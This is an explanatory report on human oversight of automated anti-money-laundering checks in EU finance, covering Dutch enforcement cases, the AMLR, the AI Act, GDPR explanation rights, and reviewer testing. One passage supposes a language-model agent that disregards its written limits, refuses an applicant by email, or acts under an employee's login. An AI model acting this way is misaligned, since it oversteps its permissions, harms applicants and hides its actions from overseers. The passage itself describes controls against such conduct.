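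That supervisor, the Dutch central bank De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), had a similar problem. DNB calculates an automatic risk score for each bank from a questionnaire, and its staff can adjust the score. The auditors found obvious errors in the data, yet DNB had adopted the automatic score unchanged for most banks in most years.

The Human Rights Board's *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024) announced two decisions by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights against ING, one of the country's largest banks. The institute also found that ING had handled a discrimination complaint negligently. According to NL Times' *ING discriminates on foreign-sounding names*, the bank had blocked several of a woman's payments since 2021 because her husband's name appeared in the description, and each time it asked for his full name, address and date of birth.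 ING denied that the names were the only reason.

In a May 2025 letter to customers, ING (2025) linked the discrimination that customers had experienced mainly to ethnic background or nationality and acknowledged that most cases arose in checks required by law. ING often blamed the way it had carried out the legal requirements rather than the requirements themselves. The chief executive apologised for unnecessary questions, poor explanations, a distrustful tone and a failure to consider customs such as the use of cash during religious holidays.

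Privacy First describes this as an admission of widespread discrimination, which goes further than ING's letter. The bank wrote of customers who "felt discriminated against" and apologised for particular practices. *ING apologizes to customers for discriminating anti-money laundering approach* (NL Times) reports that the bank called the discrimination unintentional.

Banks may find it hard to see discrimination in their own customer checks. In a self-assessment organised by the Dutch Banking Association, NVB (2024), 83 per cent of participating banks said they rarely noticed signs of it, while half had received complaints about it in the past year. In a 2025 follow-up study, DNB found that banks had made important progress, including training and better communication. These measures do not by themselves show that banks now treat customers more equally.

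### Rules, models or staff

People took part in many of these cases, so the software alone is not to blame. The law requires banks to examine politicians and their families. Filters flag names and countries. Employees write the letters, judge the answers and decide whether to close an account.

DNB accepts that its own strictness may have contributed. It told the auditors that fines and settlements had made banks avoid risk, and that it had set strict requirements for banks that had to improve their controls. It also pointed to outdated computer systems, uneven expertise, and internal instructions that are often very detailed even though the law leaves room for judgement. Employees who follow such instructions carefully will repeat any mistakes in them.

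These causes combined in the ING payments. A filter probably stopped the first payment. Once the woman had given her husband's date of birth, the bank had what it needed to tell him apart from anyone on a sanctions list, and it could have recorded that. Instead, it asked again for each new payment, a failure of procedure that a more accurate model would not necessarily have fixed.

A bank could find out where the disparity begins by comparing the stages of its process. Suppose people with foreign-sounding names make up 25 per cent of its customers. If they account for 60 per cent of alerts and 62 per cent of reports, the rules or the model produce nearly all of the difference, and the reviewers do not reduce it. If they account for 30 per cent of alerts but 62 per cent of reports, most of the difference arises after the software raises the alerts. The Dutch audit has a figure only for the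 last stage, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Even this comparison would not settle whether the treatment is justified, because nobody knows how much laundering each group commits. But the bank could use it to decide whether to change its filters or its instructions to staff, which is a more useful starting point than a general promise of more human review.

### Oversight as an excuse, and the calls for a ban

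Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to do things that the evidence shows they do badly. In his view, the policies make a faulty system look acceptable because someone is officially responsible for catching its errors, and when the system causes harm, the reviewer is blamed instead of the people who chose or built it.

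Green would require an institution to justify why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. Green would also let the public review that justification. Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies easily to a bank that defends a poor risk model by pointing to the analyst who clicks "confirm". It is weaker against a bank that has tested both the model and the analyst.

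Others want to ban the systems altogether. Privacy First reports that Amnesty International called in June 2026 for a ban on risk profiling systems that identify potential offenders, because it considers them a breach of international law. A month earlier, the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism urged the government to stop using data-driven profiling to detect fraud and crime. Privacy First itself proposes a ban for private firms, partly because it considers looking for money launderers a public task. It considers both the systems and the firms using them immature, and wants public professionals under independent supervision to do the work instead.

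The strongest point in this case is that a bank needs to show that treating some groups more strictly helps to catch criminals. The Dutch auditors found no evaluation that measured the results of the approach as a whole. Without such evidence, a bank is asking those customers to bear a burden for an unknown benefit.

The argument for the ban is less convincing. Privacy First also wants firms to reduce monitoring of low-risk customers and concentrate on high-risk groups, but somebody would have to decide who belongs in those groups. If employees did this by hand, they would still be profiling customers, with less consistency and fewer records for an auditor to examine. AMLA also could not introduce the ban through guidelines, because the AMLR expressly permits automated processes.

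The Algemene Rekenkamer advised DNB and the financial intelligence unit to make better use of modern techniques, rather than to do less data analysis. DNB could then see how the checks affect customers, and the unit could find the most important reports. The Dutch finance and justice ministers agreed that the approach had not worked well in recent years and called discrimination unacceptable. They said a new approach, presented in May 2025, already dealt with many of the findings. The auditors answered that its ambitions were not new and that, after three improvement plans since 2019, it was time for concrete steps.

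### The case for automation

Supporters of automation point to the weaknesses of human judgement. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment discriminated even without AI, and the fair version of the AI reduced one of their biases. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), people acting as advisers endorsed 13.3 per cent of high-risk fraudulent investments, while AI models endorsed almost none. People were also much more likely than the models to drop their warnings when an investor pressed them.

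In the same experiment, the models endorsed only 44.1 per cent of low-risk investments, compared with 78.3 per cent for people. A cautious model catches more fraud partly by rejecting more sound cases, and the error that matters to an innocent applicant like Kovač is a wrongful rejection. Most of the participants scored well on financial literacy, but their task was to advise investors, not to investigate them.

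Results from working systems are promising but narrow. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money, and writes a narrative of each case. Over one month with three analysts, the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302, and the share that were useful rose from 61 to more than 89 per cent. Useless alerts therefore fell from roughly 82 a month to 33, while useful ones roughly doubled. The analysts also reported that the narratives reduced their mental effort.

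The analysts who judge whether an alert is useful also read the software's explanation of why it is suspicious. If a fluent explanation persuades them too easily, they will rate a larger share of alerts as useful even though the software has not improved. Having a second group judge a sample of alerts without the explanations would show whether this had happened.

In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six experienced investigators rated suspicious transaction reports drafted by AI. They put the time saved at 61 per cent and the completeness of the drafts at 70 per cent, so an investigator still has to notice what is missing. The evaluation recorded the investigators' opinions and did not measure how many omissions they would have failed to catch.

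According to Alessa's *Reducing False Positives With AI*, a software vendor's blog post, US Under Secretary John Hurley told a conference that firms should not face penalties for past gaps they uncover when using AI to reduce false positives. That is sensible, since a bank that fears punishment for its old mistakes has a reason not to look for them. The same protection would be useful for banks that investigate whether their checks discriminate.

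### Review designs with some measured support

Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine argue that the law should require tests of human oversight. They mention British child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, but they also report an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. If oversight works in some settings but not others, a firm has to test whether its own reviewers correct the machine's errors.

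In one design, the reviewer judges the case before seeing the score. Kovač's analyst would read the article and the application, record whether the two women are the same person, and only then see the software's answer. If the answers differed, the analyst would look again or ask a colleague. The tutoring experiment supports this indirectly, because people who saw no suggestion made fewer errors when the AI was wrong. But in the second fraud experiment analysts were less accurate without the score, so they should still see it afterwards. Reviewing this way takes longer, though a firm could limit the extra time by using the design only for refusals and a sample of other cases. The firm could also use the recorded first judgements to tell whether an analyst who usually agrees with the software is thinking independently or copying it.

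Seeded test cases are files with a known answer that a firm hides among an analyst's ordinary work. They are attractive mainly because real cases rarely have a known answer. They would show whether the analyst notices wrong recommendations, but there seems to be no published trial of them with financial-crime reviewers. Ten cases would be enough to expose a serious problem, because an analyst who notices 70 per cent of wrong recommendations has only about a 3 per cent chance of catching all ten. Half the cases should involve innocent people whom the software wrongly flags. Otherwise an analyst could pass by treating everyone as a suspect.

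The third design sends uncertain cases to people and automates the rest. The online retailer in the fraud experiments worked this way. Its model automatically approved 82.1 per cent of payments and declined 3.2 per cent, and analysts reviewed most of the others. The analysts improved the financial result compared with approving everything, but still missed half the fraud, because the uncertain cases are the hardest. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes a similar policy for AI agents that investigate cases, and notes that it is unclear whether such an agent improves on the model that raised the alert.

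A fund manager could use this division for alerts, but not for accepting or refusing investors, which the AMLR reserves for human intervention. The division also does not address errors that the model makes with high confidence. If a model has learned to treat foreign names as suspicious, its confidence may be very high in the same cases where it is unfair. The random checks already suggested for closed alerts would help with this too, provided reviewers do not know which cases were chosen at random.

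## Enforcing the boundary and proving it to supervisors

The AMLR does not let software refuse Marta Kovač without human intervention. The fund manager needs controls inside the system to enforce this rule, because a written policy cannot stop a program from changing the status of her application to "refused". The manager also needs records that let a supervisor confirm, perhaps years later, that a person made the decision.

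### Controls that hold the software back

The most reliable control is to give the software no permission to carry out the decision. In the manager's investor register, the screening software can add a recommendation to Kovač's file, but only an employee who has logged in under their own name can accept or refuse her. The register itself should enforce this limit, because a language-model agent may misread or disregard a written instruction.

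Software can also refuse someone indirectly. An agent with email access might tell Kovač that her application has failed, or a clean-up rule might delete every application that stays incomplete for 30 days. The manager has to find and close these routes. Each approval should apply only to the version of the file that the employee saw, so that it lapses if the software adds another match. Agents should never work through an employee's login, because the records would then attribute the agent's actions to the employee. After each update, a tester can use the software's account to try to refuse a fictitious applicant, and keep the error message as evidence.

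A required written reason commits the reviewer to something others can check. "Suspect is 58 and owns a haulage company; applicant is a 34-year-old dentist" is enough, and takes less than a minute to type. A drop-down menu is faster but makes it easy to pick the first plausible entry. If an agent drafts the reason, the reviewer should write the decisive fact before seeing the draft.

For severe outcomes, such as refusing an investor or freezing an account for weeks, a second reviewer helps if they judge the case independently. Suppose software wrongly recommends 100 refusals and the first reviewer misses 20 of them. A second reviewer who also misses one in five would leave four. If the second reviewer copies the first in half of those 20 cases, 12 wrong refusals remain. The second reviewer should therefore record a view before seeing the first reviewer's.

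Caseload limits work better when they are set in minutes rather than in number of files. An analyst who reviews for six hours a day can handle 78 files if four fifths of them take two minutes each and the rest take 15. If the share of difficult files doubles, the same analyst can handle only 50. A fixed limit of 78 would then push the analyst to hurry through the files that most need attention.

A stop function lets a named employee switch off the automated part at once, without asking the vendor. Sanctions checks and basic monitoring have to keep running, so the bank in the earlier triage example would switch off only the model that closes alerts. That model closes about 3,500 alerts a week, so each week without it adds roughly 580 hours of work, and the bank needs to know in advance who will do that work. The bank also has to review the alerts the faulty model already closed, which it can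 find only if its records show which version closed each alert.

### The AI Act as a benchmark

Articles 12, 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover logs, human oversight and the duties of deployers. They will apply only to high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027, so most anti-money-laundering software will not be covered. Firms whose systems are not high-risk can still use these articles as a checklist.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help the provider and deployer notice risks and monitor how the system works. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Except in some law enforcement and border uses,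 a deployer may act on a match from remote biometric identification only after two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the hidden search for Kovač's face among known fraudsters counts as remote identification, one analyst's confirmation would not be enough.

According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to competent people who have the necessary training, authority and support. It must also ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the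 internal governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the logs with the records those rules require.

These articles are an incomplete benchmark for the AMLR because Article 14 concerns whether people are able to intervene, whereas Article 76(5) of the AMLR requires them to intervene in each decision on its list.

### The file on one decision

A useful record lets someone who was not there reconstruct the decision. For Kovač's application, it might contain these entries:

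| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data the reviewer saw | The application and a saved copy of the newspaper article |
| Software version | Screening tool 4.2, alert threshold 0.85 |
| Score and recommendation | 0.92; "possible match, refer to analyst" |
| Reviewer | A named employee of the manager with authority to accept or refuse |
| Time spent | Six minutes, both documents opened |
| Reason | The suspect is 58 and owns a haulage company; the applicant is a 34-year-old dentist |
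| Change made | Match discarded, risk rating returned to low, applicant accepted |

The system should create most of these entries automatically, because reviewers who fill in their own times tend to write what the firm expects. Even with automatic entries, six minutes with a file open may include a telephone call about something else, so the recorded times are better evidence that a review was too short than that a long one was thorough.

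### Bunq against the Dutch central bank

Two disputes between DNB and bunq, the online bank that won the access case in The Hague, show most clearly how much a supervisor can demand in practice.

The first began in 2019, when DNB ordered bunq to change its customer checks. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* explains that bunq used data analysis and AI to give each new customer a standard profile, for example someone aged 18 to 60 who makes up to 150 payments a month and keeps no more than €10,000 in the account. DNB did not accept this as an inquiry into what the customer wanted the account for.

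The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law, largely disagreed with DNB on 18 October 2022. Dutch law required bunq to establish the purpose of the relationship but did not prescribe a method, so bunq could derive the purpose from the profile. According to Vixio's *'A Historic Day'*, the tribunal noted that bunq had explained in detail how its method worked and why it minimised the risk of money laundering. The tribunal also held that DNB had not proved that bunq's monitoring of private customers was inadequate.

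The tribunal upheld other parts of the order because bunq had not properly investigated the source of customers' money or followed the rules on politically exposed persons. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds that bunq had failed to establish who ultimately owned some customers. The ruling supports a bank that can explain its automated method, but the tribunal did not examine whether human reviewers were doing their work, and it interpreted Dutch rules that the AMLR will replace. AMLA's due diligence standards specify the information firms must collect, which may leave less room for a standard profile.

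The second dispute was about the reviewers. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) announced a €2.6 million fine for failings between January 2021 and May 2022 in the files of four high-risk customers. bunq objected, and DNB rejected the objection in its *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025). bunq appealed on 24 November 2025, so a court could still overturn the fine.

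At the time, bunq monitored payments with rules and machine learning. Analysts reviewed alerts one at a time or in batches and chose a reason from a list when closing them. The files for many alerts contained no record of a review. bunq argued that a missing note does not prove that nobody reviewed the alert. DNB replied that the customer file must show the review, and that the bank bears the risk if it does not.

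The batches made bunq's position worse. The bank first mentioned them in June 2025, almost three years after DNB stressed that it needed complete files. The lists bunq then supplied had no dates, and their alert numbers did not match those in its earlier lists. One batch combined a credit card transaction with payments involving financial institutions, although bunq had described batches as groups of similar transactions.

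The reasons from the list sometimes did not match the payments. bunq closed alerts on incoming money with a note that the customer used the account for "regular business expenses". It also reported one round-sum transaction to the financial intelligence unit but not another with the same counterparty, without recording why.

bunq objected that its analysts handle thousands of alerts while DNB could study four files at leisure, and that a system can miss fewer suspicious payments only by raising more false alarms. DNB accepted that no system is watertight. It answered that analysts who look at the customer's whole history can notice similar payments that raised no alert.

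bunq has a point about hindsight, since a pattern is easier to see once someone has decided to look for it. Four files chosen from high-risk customers also say little about how often its analysts made such mistakes. But neither objection excuses a reason that is plainly wrong for the payment it describes. The Hague court had accepted bunq's account that employees decided what to do about an alert. That case concerned a later period, so the fine does not contradict it, but a supervisor can ask for the files behind such an account.

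DNB brought a similar case against a much larger bank in July 2026. The Straits Times' *Dutch central bank fines ABN Amro $12.5 million* reports a fine of €8.5 million over five client files. The warning signs included large cash withdrawals and apparent attempts to evade sanctions against Russia, and the bank accepted DNB's conclusion that it had not investigated them thoroughly enough.

A firm cannot defend poor controls by showing that nothing went wrong. *Sanctions Fine From Financial Markets Authority Upheld But Reduced On Appeal* (Handley, 2026) describes a Dutch manager of seven property funds that did not screen its customers against sanctions lists between 2017 and 2022. None of the customers was on a list, and the manager said it often knew them personally. The Rotterdam District Court considered both points irrelevant to the manager's legal duties.

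### What an override rate can hide

Good files on single decisions do not show whether reviewers as a group correct the software. Firms often measure this by the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change. In this invented example, two firms have the same rate:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overrides | 50 (0.5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
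| Wrong recommendations (unknown to the firm) | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 48 | 45 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendations left in place | 12 | 555 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 40 | 32 | 3 |

Firm A has an accurate model and attentive reviewers, while Firm B has a poor model and reviewers who approve almost everything. Neither firm knows how many recommendations were wrong, so neither can tell from the 0.5 per cent whether its model and reviewers are working well.

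Firm A's reviewers catch 80 per cent of the seeded errors that the firm hid among their ordinary work, while Firm B's catch 7.5 per cent. Each firm can then estimate how many wrong recommendations its model made by rechecking its 50 overrides and dividing the number that were justified by the share of seeded errors its reviewers caught. This gives 60 wrong recommendations for Firm A (48 ÷ 0.8) and 600 for Firm B (45 ÷ 0.075).

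The second estimate is rough because it rests on only forty test cases. At the 95 per cent confidence level, Firm B's model could have made from about 220 to 2,900 errors, but even the lowest figure is far above Firm A's range of 53 to 75. The estimates also assume that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the test files contain only obvious mistakes, a firm will overrate its reviewers and underestimate its model's errors. A firm can check for this by having a colleague review a random sample of real cases again without seeing the first result.

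The firm must remove test files before they lead to a real refusal or report. Because the GDPR also protects employees' data, the firm should tell reviewers that it uses such tests, but not which files are tests. A minimum override rate would be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by overturning correct recommendations.

Reversals after complaints add some information, but mostly about customers who know enough to complain. If a firm refuses 1,000 people, 20 complain and 12 succeed, it has reversed 60 per cent of the contested refusals and 1.2 per cent of all refusals, but neither figure is its error rate. Repeated successful complaints about the same list or model version are more useful because they indicate where to look for errors.

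Validation reports should bring these measures together and include the tests that went badly. According to CMS, AMLA's June draft of the monitoring guidelines expects firms to review their monitoring in light of its actual performance, past escalations and reports, and new threats. Firms must be able to explain to supervisors what their tools do, and using advanced technology does not in itself prove that monitoring works.

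### The impact assessment and the time limit for records

A firm should plan most of this evidence before it switches the software on. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that forms the basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This provision does not include the word "solely", so adding a human reviewer does not remove the duty.

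The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures to reduce them. For the fund manager, one risk is that a name match wrongly links an investor to a stranger's criminal investigation. The measures might include a second reviewer for refusals and quarterly seeded tests. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the manager must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts. The manager must also revisit the assessment when the risk changes, such as when the administrator replaces a name-matching rule with an agent that reads news articles. Auditors can compare the assessment with the logs. If the manager promised ten minutes of review for every refusal and the logs show 40 seconds, they can use the assessment as evidence against the manager.

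The AMLR requires firms to keep the documents they collect for due diligence, their assessments of possible suspicions, and records of their due diligence decisions, including refusals, with the justifications. They must keep these for five years from the end of the relationship, the occasional transaction, or the refusal. If the manager refuses Kovač on 1 March 2028, it must keep her file until 1 March 2033. If it accepts her and she remains an investor until 2048, it must keep the file until 2053. The firm must then generally delete the personal data, although an authority can require it to keep the data for up to five more years in a particular case.

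The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would therefore be far too short for entries that help to explain a decision. The AMLR allows a firm to keep references to documents instead of copies, but only if it can produce the information immediately and nobody can alter it. A link to a newspaper's website does not meet those conditions. The AMLR does not expressly require a working copy of every old model, which might be impossible to run after 20 years anyway. Keeping the inputs, score, threshold and documentation of each version is more realistic. But the GDPR limits how much data a firm can collect, and a firm would struggle to justify storing a record of every mouse movement its reviewers made.

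### When an administrator does the work

Kovač's fund manager remains liable for what its administrator does, but much of the evidence is on the administrator's computers. AMLA published draft guidelines on such arrangements on 26 November 2026. Arthur Cox's *AMLA Consults On AML Outsourcing, Reliance And Third-Party Arrangements* (2026) explains that firms would first have to classify each arrangement. The administrator's screening of investors is outsourcing. The fund's use of a bank's identification of Kovač is reliance, which covers initial due diligence but not later monitoring. Software and databases that support work a firm does itself belong to a separate group of third-party arrangements.

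Under the draft, due diligence, transaction monitoring, sanctions compliance and internal controls would in principle count as critical functions, subject to the firm's own assessment. Critical functions face stricter expectations for contracts, subcontractors and exit plans. The manager would keep a record of its providers and their tasks, and aim to notify its supervisor 28 working days before outsourcing begins. If the manager relies on a bank, it would need immediate access to the identification data and receive supporting documents within five working days of requesting them.

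The classification leaves a gap in Kovač's case because the administrator holds the software licence, and the manager has no contract with the vendor whose tool produced the match. The manager can obtain the model version, the threshold and the test results only if its contract with the administrator guarantees them. That contract should also let the manager run seeded tests, have automatic closures stopped and take the decision records with it when it changes administrators. Without the right to take the records, the manager could lose access to files it must keep for years.

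Such an arrangement failed badly at Coinbase Europe, a crypto platform. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) reports that the platform left the operation of its monitoring system to a sister company in the United States. Because of configuration errors, five of the system's 21 high-risk scenarios did not work fully between April 2021 and April 2022. The system failed to monitor 30,442,437 transactions properly, about 31 per cent of the platform's total in that period.

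The sister company corrected the errors and by August 2022 had identified 184,790 transactions that needed review. It did not start reviewing them until May 2023 and finished in March 2025. The review led to 2,708 suspicious transaction reports, some of them years late. Coinbase Europe had received a document describing the failure in February 2023 but did not ask further questions, and it did not inform the central bank until that November. It accepted a fine of €21,464,734, after a 30 per cent discount for settling.

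Careful analysts could not have prevented this, because the faulty scenarios raised no alerts for them to review. The system had failed to match transactions with certain high-risk blockchain addresses. Regular test transactions with known addresses of each type could have exposed the fault within days, and Coinbase Europe could have demanded the results from its sister company. Legal 500's *This Week's Edition Of The FIG Top 5 At 5* (2026) reports that the Central Bank of Ireland is now consulting on new third-party risk guidance that covers both AI providers and services within a group.

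AMLA's consultation closes on 26 February 2027. Arthur Cox expects final guidelines in the second quarter, so managers may see them only days before the AMLR applies on 10 July. The guidelines would cover arrangements that a firm enters into, reviews or amends after the guidelines' own application date, which has not been set. A manager would gain little by putting off the review of an old contract to avoid them, because the AMLR's own outsourcing rules will apply to that contract anyway.

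## What affected investors must be told

An investor has narrower rights than a supervisor, who can demand the whole file on a decision. The investor's rights come from several laws and apply at different times. Marta Kovač should receive a notice before the software screens her. She can ask for an explanation once the fund manager has decided, and she can request her data for as long as the manager holds it.

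### Before screening

When a firm collects data directly from someone, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell that person at that moment who controls the data, why and on what legal basis it will use the data, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and what rights the person has. Kovač types her details into the administrator's web form, so the notice belongs on that form and should name the fund manager, which she might otherwise overlook.

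When data come from another source, such as a news report, the firm must also describe the kinds of data and where they came from within a month, under Article 14. This duty does not apply where EU or national law expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects the person's interests. A fund manager would gain little from that exception, because the AMLR has its own notice duty. Under Article 76(2), a firm may process sensitive data only if it informs "customers or prospective customers" that it may do so. Article 76(3) extends that condition to data about crime. Before the manager looks for reports linking Kovač to an offence, it should therefore tell her that it may do so.

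If software alone will make decisions with serious effects, the notice must also disclose this, give meaningful information about the logic involved and describe the likely consequences. A list of data types is not enough. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a fine that the Swedish data protection authority imposed on Klarna Bank in March 2022 over its notices about automated credit decisions and fraud detection. Klarna had listed categories such as contact details and financial information, but the authority also expected it to explain which circumstances always lead to a refusal.

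That standard suits fixed rules better than machine-learning models. A bank can easily tell customers that it always declines cards reported stolen. But a fraud model may stop a transfer to a new payee at three in the morning and let a similar one through the next night, because dozens of other factors differ. The bank can describe the model's main factors in advance but can explain a particular refusal only afterwards.

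A short notice would be enough for Kovač's fund: "Software compares your name with sanctions lists, lists of people in public office and news reports, including those about crime. It also calculates a risk rating. An employee decides whether to accept you. We must refuse your application if we cannot verify your identity." This would not help launderers, who already know it all. The manager would still have to add the standard details, such as how long it keeps the data.

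### When the firm decides

Once the manager has decided, Kovač has the right as a customer, under Article 76(5)(c) of the AMLR, to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it. This provision excludes suspicious transaction reports, and the ban on tipping off further limits what a firm can reveal.

The right to ask about a decision, like the rest of Article 76(5), applies whether or not an employee took part in the decision and however serious its effect is. Kovač can ask about a request for proof of her wealth as well as about a refusal.

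The regulation sets no deadline or required form for an explanation and does not list what it must include. The words "may obtain" suggest that the firm can wait until the customer asks, and the paragraph does not expressly require the firm to tell customers that they can ask. Customers who don't know about the right are unlikely to use it, so a refusal letter should mention it. A firm could adopt the GDPR's general deadline for requests, which is one month, with up to two more for complex cases. However, a month is a long time for someone whose bank account is at stake, and an employee who wrote down a proper reason when the decision was made can send it much sooner.

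The explanation has to cover "the decision reached by the obliged entity", which is more than the software's output. Suppose the software rates Kovač as low-risk, but an employee refuses her after mistaking her for the Marta Kovács in the article. Even a complete explanation of the risk model would omit the reason for the refusal. The manager has to explain what the software contributed and why the employee agreed or disagreed with it.

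A challenge should go to someone who did not take the first decision and who can change it. The AMLR does not require this, but an employee who has already overlooked the difference in age may well overlook it again. The AMLR also does not oblige the manager to accept Kovač as an investor once she has shown that the match was wrong. But if the manager still refuses her, it needs a different reason, and she can ask for an explanation of that reason too.

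### On request: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, Kovač can ask the manager whether it holds data about her and obtain a first copy for free. The copy includes her risk score, the news match and what she entered in the form. Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on this requirement.

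The case began when a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the judgment. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment to her, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret.

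The company lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand her score. But when CK tried to enforce the ruling, Vienna's city council decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had given her no more information since the ruling. CK then took the case to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

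That court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the operator had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

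The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to tell which of her data the company had used, because otherwise she could not effectively put her case or contest the result. The company had to explain the calculation even if it was complex. If the score given to her differed from the one used against her, the company also had to explain the difference.

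The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. In Kovač's case, the manager could truthfully write that 1 minus 1/12 is 0.92, which is above the threshold of 0.85. Kovač would learn nothing from this unless someone also told her that the software had compared her name with that of a suspect in Hungary.

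The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose Kovač's risk score is 65, the software recommends refusal above 60, and the news match accounts for 40 points. The manager can tell her that without the match her score would have been 25, so that she knows what to dispute.

This method can also mislead. If a smaller investment would have taken seven points off her score, the manager could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with €5,000 instead of €50,000. She might reapply with the smaller amount and never discover that the manager had confused her with someone else. A firm should therefore describe the change that reveals the decisive factor, especially when that factor may be an error.

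### Trade secrets and decisions that people take

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot decide the result of that assessment in advance.

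The procedure prevents a firm from refusing to explain further simply by claiming a trade secret, but it is slow. CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract had been in the courts for more than five years when the Court of Justice ruled. Most of what Kovač needs, however, is not secret. The vendor has no legitimate interest in hiding that its software found a newspaper article, though it may have one in hiding how the software weighs rare surnames.

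The judgment's main weakness for investors is its scope. The Court answered questions about decisions covered by Article 22, but the AMLR requires human intervention in most decisions that matter to an applicant. If an employee of the manager genuinely reviews Kovač's file, she may have no right under Article 15(1)(h) to an account of the logic. The GDPR requires that information "at least" for automated decisions, which could be read as extending the right to other decisions, and Mike reports that national courts disagree on this point. In the bunq case, the court in The Hague took the narrower view.

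It would be strange if adding a human reviewer left the investor knowing less. The AMLR's right to an explanation largely prevents this for customers. It would make sense to interpret that right in line with Dun & Bradstreet Austria, because the AMLR and the GDPR both give people an explanation so that they can contest a decision. However, no court has yet done so, and the AMLR's wording does not mention the software's logic.

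### Fines for refusals without reasons

Data protection authorities have punished firms for failing to explain refusals. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a press release from Hamburg's data protection authority, announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. Its software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked.

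The authority reduced the fine substantially because the company cooperated and made considerable efforts to improve how it answered such requests. The company accepted the fine. Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that an organisation whose software decides about people must be able to explain the main reasons for a decision in terms they can understand.

Berlin's authority had already fined a bank €300,000 over an automated credit card refusal, according to BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023). The Berlin and Hamburg cases both concerned credit, where a firm seldom has to keep a suspicion confidential. A fund manager has better grounds for withholding some details, but sending everyone a standard letter without reasons would be hard to distinguish from what the Hamburg company did.

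The Hamburg case also shows that firms are likely to fail when customers ask why they were refused. The company had no adequate process for answering that question, and this came to light without anyone having to reverse-engineer the model. A firm can test its own process cheaply by having an employee submit a fictitious application, wait for the refusal and ask for the reason.

### Who holds which right

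An investor's rights depend on whether the investor is a natural person or a company, because the GDPR protects only natural persons, while a customer under the AMLR may also be a company. The table covers decisions that involve automated processing and excludes anything the firm may lawfully withhold.

| Who is asking | GDPR notice and access to data | GDPR explanation of the logic | AMLR explanation and challenge |
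|---|---|---|---|
| An individual investor | Yes | Yes, if software alone took a decision with a serious effect; otherwise disputed | Yes |
| A company that invests | No | No | Yes |
| The company's beneficial owner | Yes, for the owner's own data | Only if such a decision concerns the owner personally | No, but the company can ask |
| A rejected applicant | Yes, if the applicant is an individual | As for an individual investor; no for a company | Probably yes, for individuals and companies |

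Suppose Kovač applies through her dental company, in which a colleague holds a minority share. Kovač is a beneficial owner, meaning a person who ultimately owns or controls the company, and the manager refuses the company because of the news match. The company is the customer, so it can ask for the AMLR explanation, while Kovač can ask for her own data under the GDPR. A full answer to the company might reveal to her colleague that the manager suspected a link between Kovač and a criminal investigation. The manager should tell the company that the refusal resulted from a check on one of its owners, and send the details to Kovač.

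The last row is less certain because the AMLR does not define "customer". Article 76(2) mentions "customers or prospective customers", but Article 76(5) gives the right to an explanation only to "the customer". A firm could therefore argue that the legislature deliberately excluded applicants from that right.

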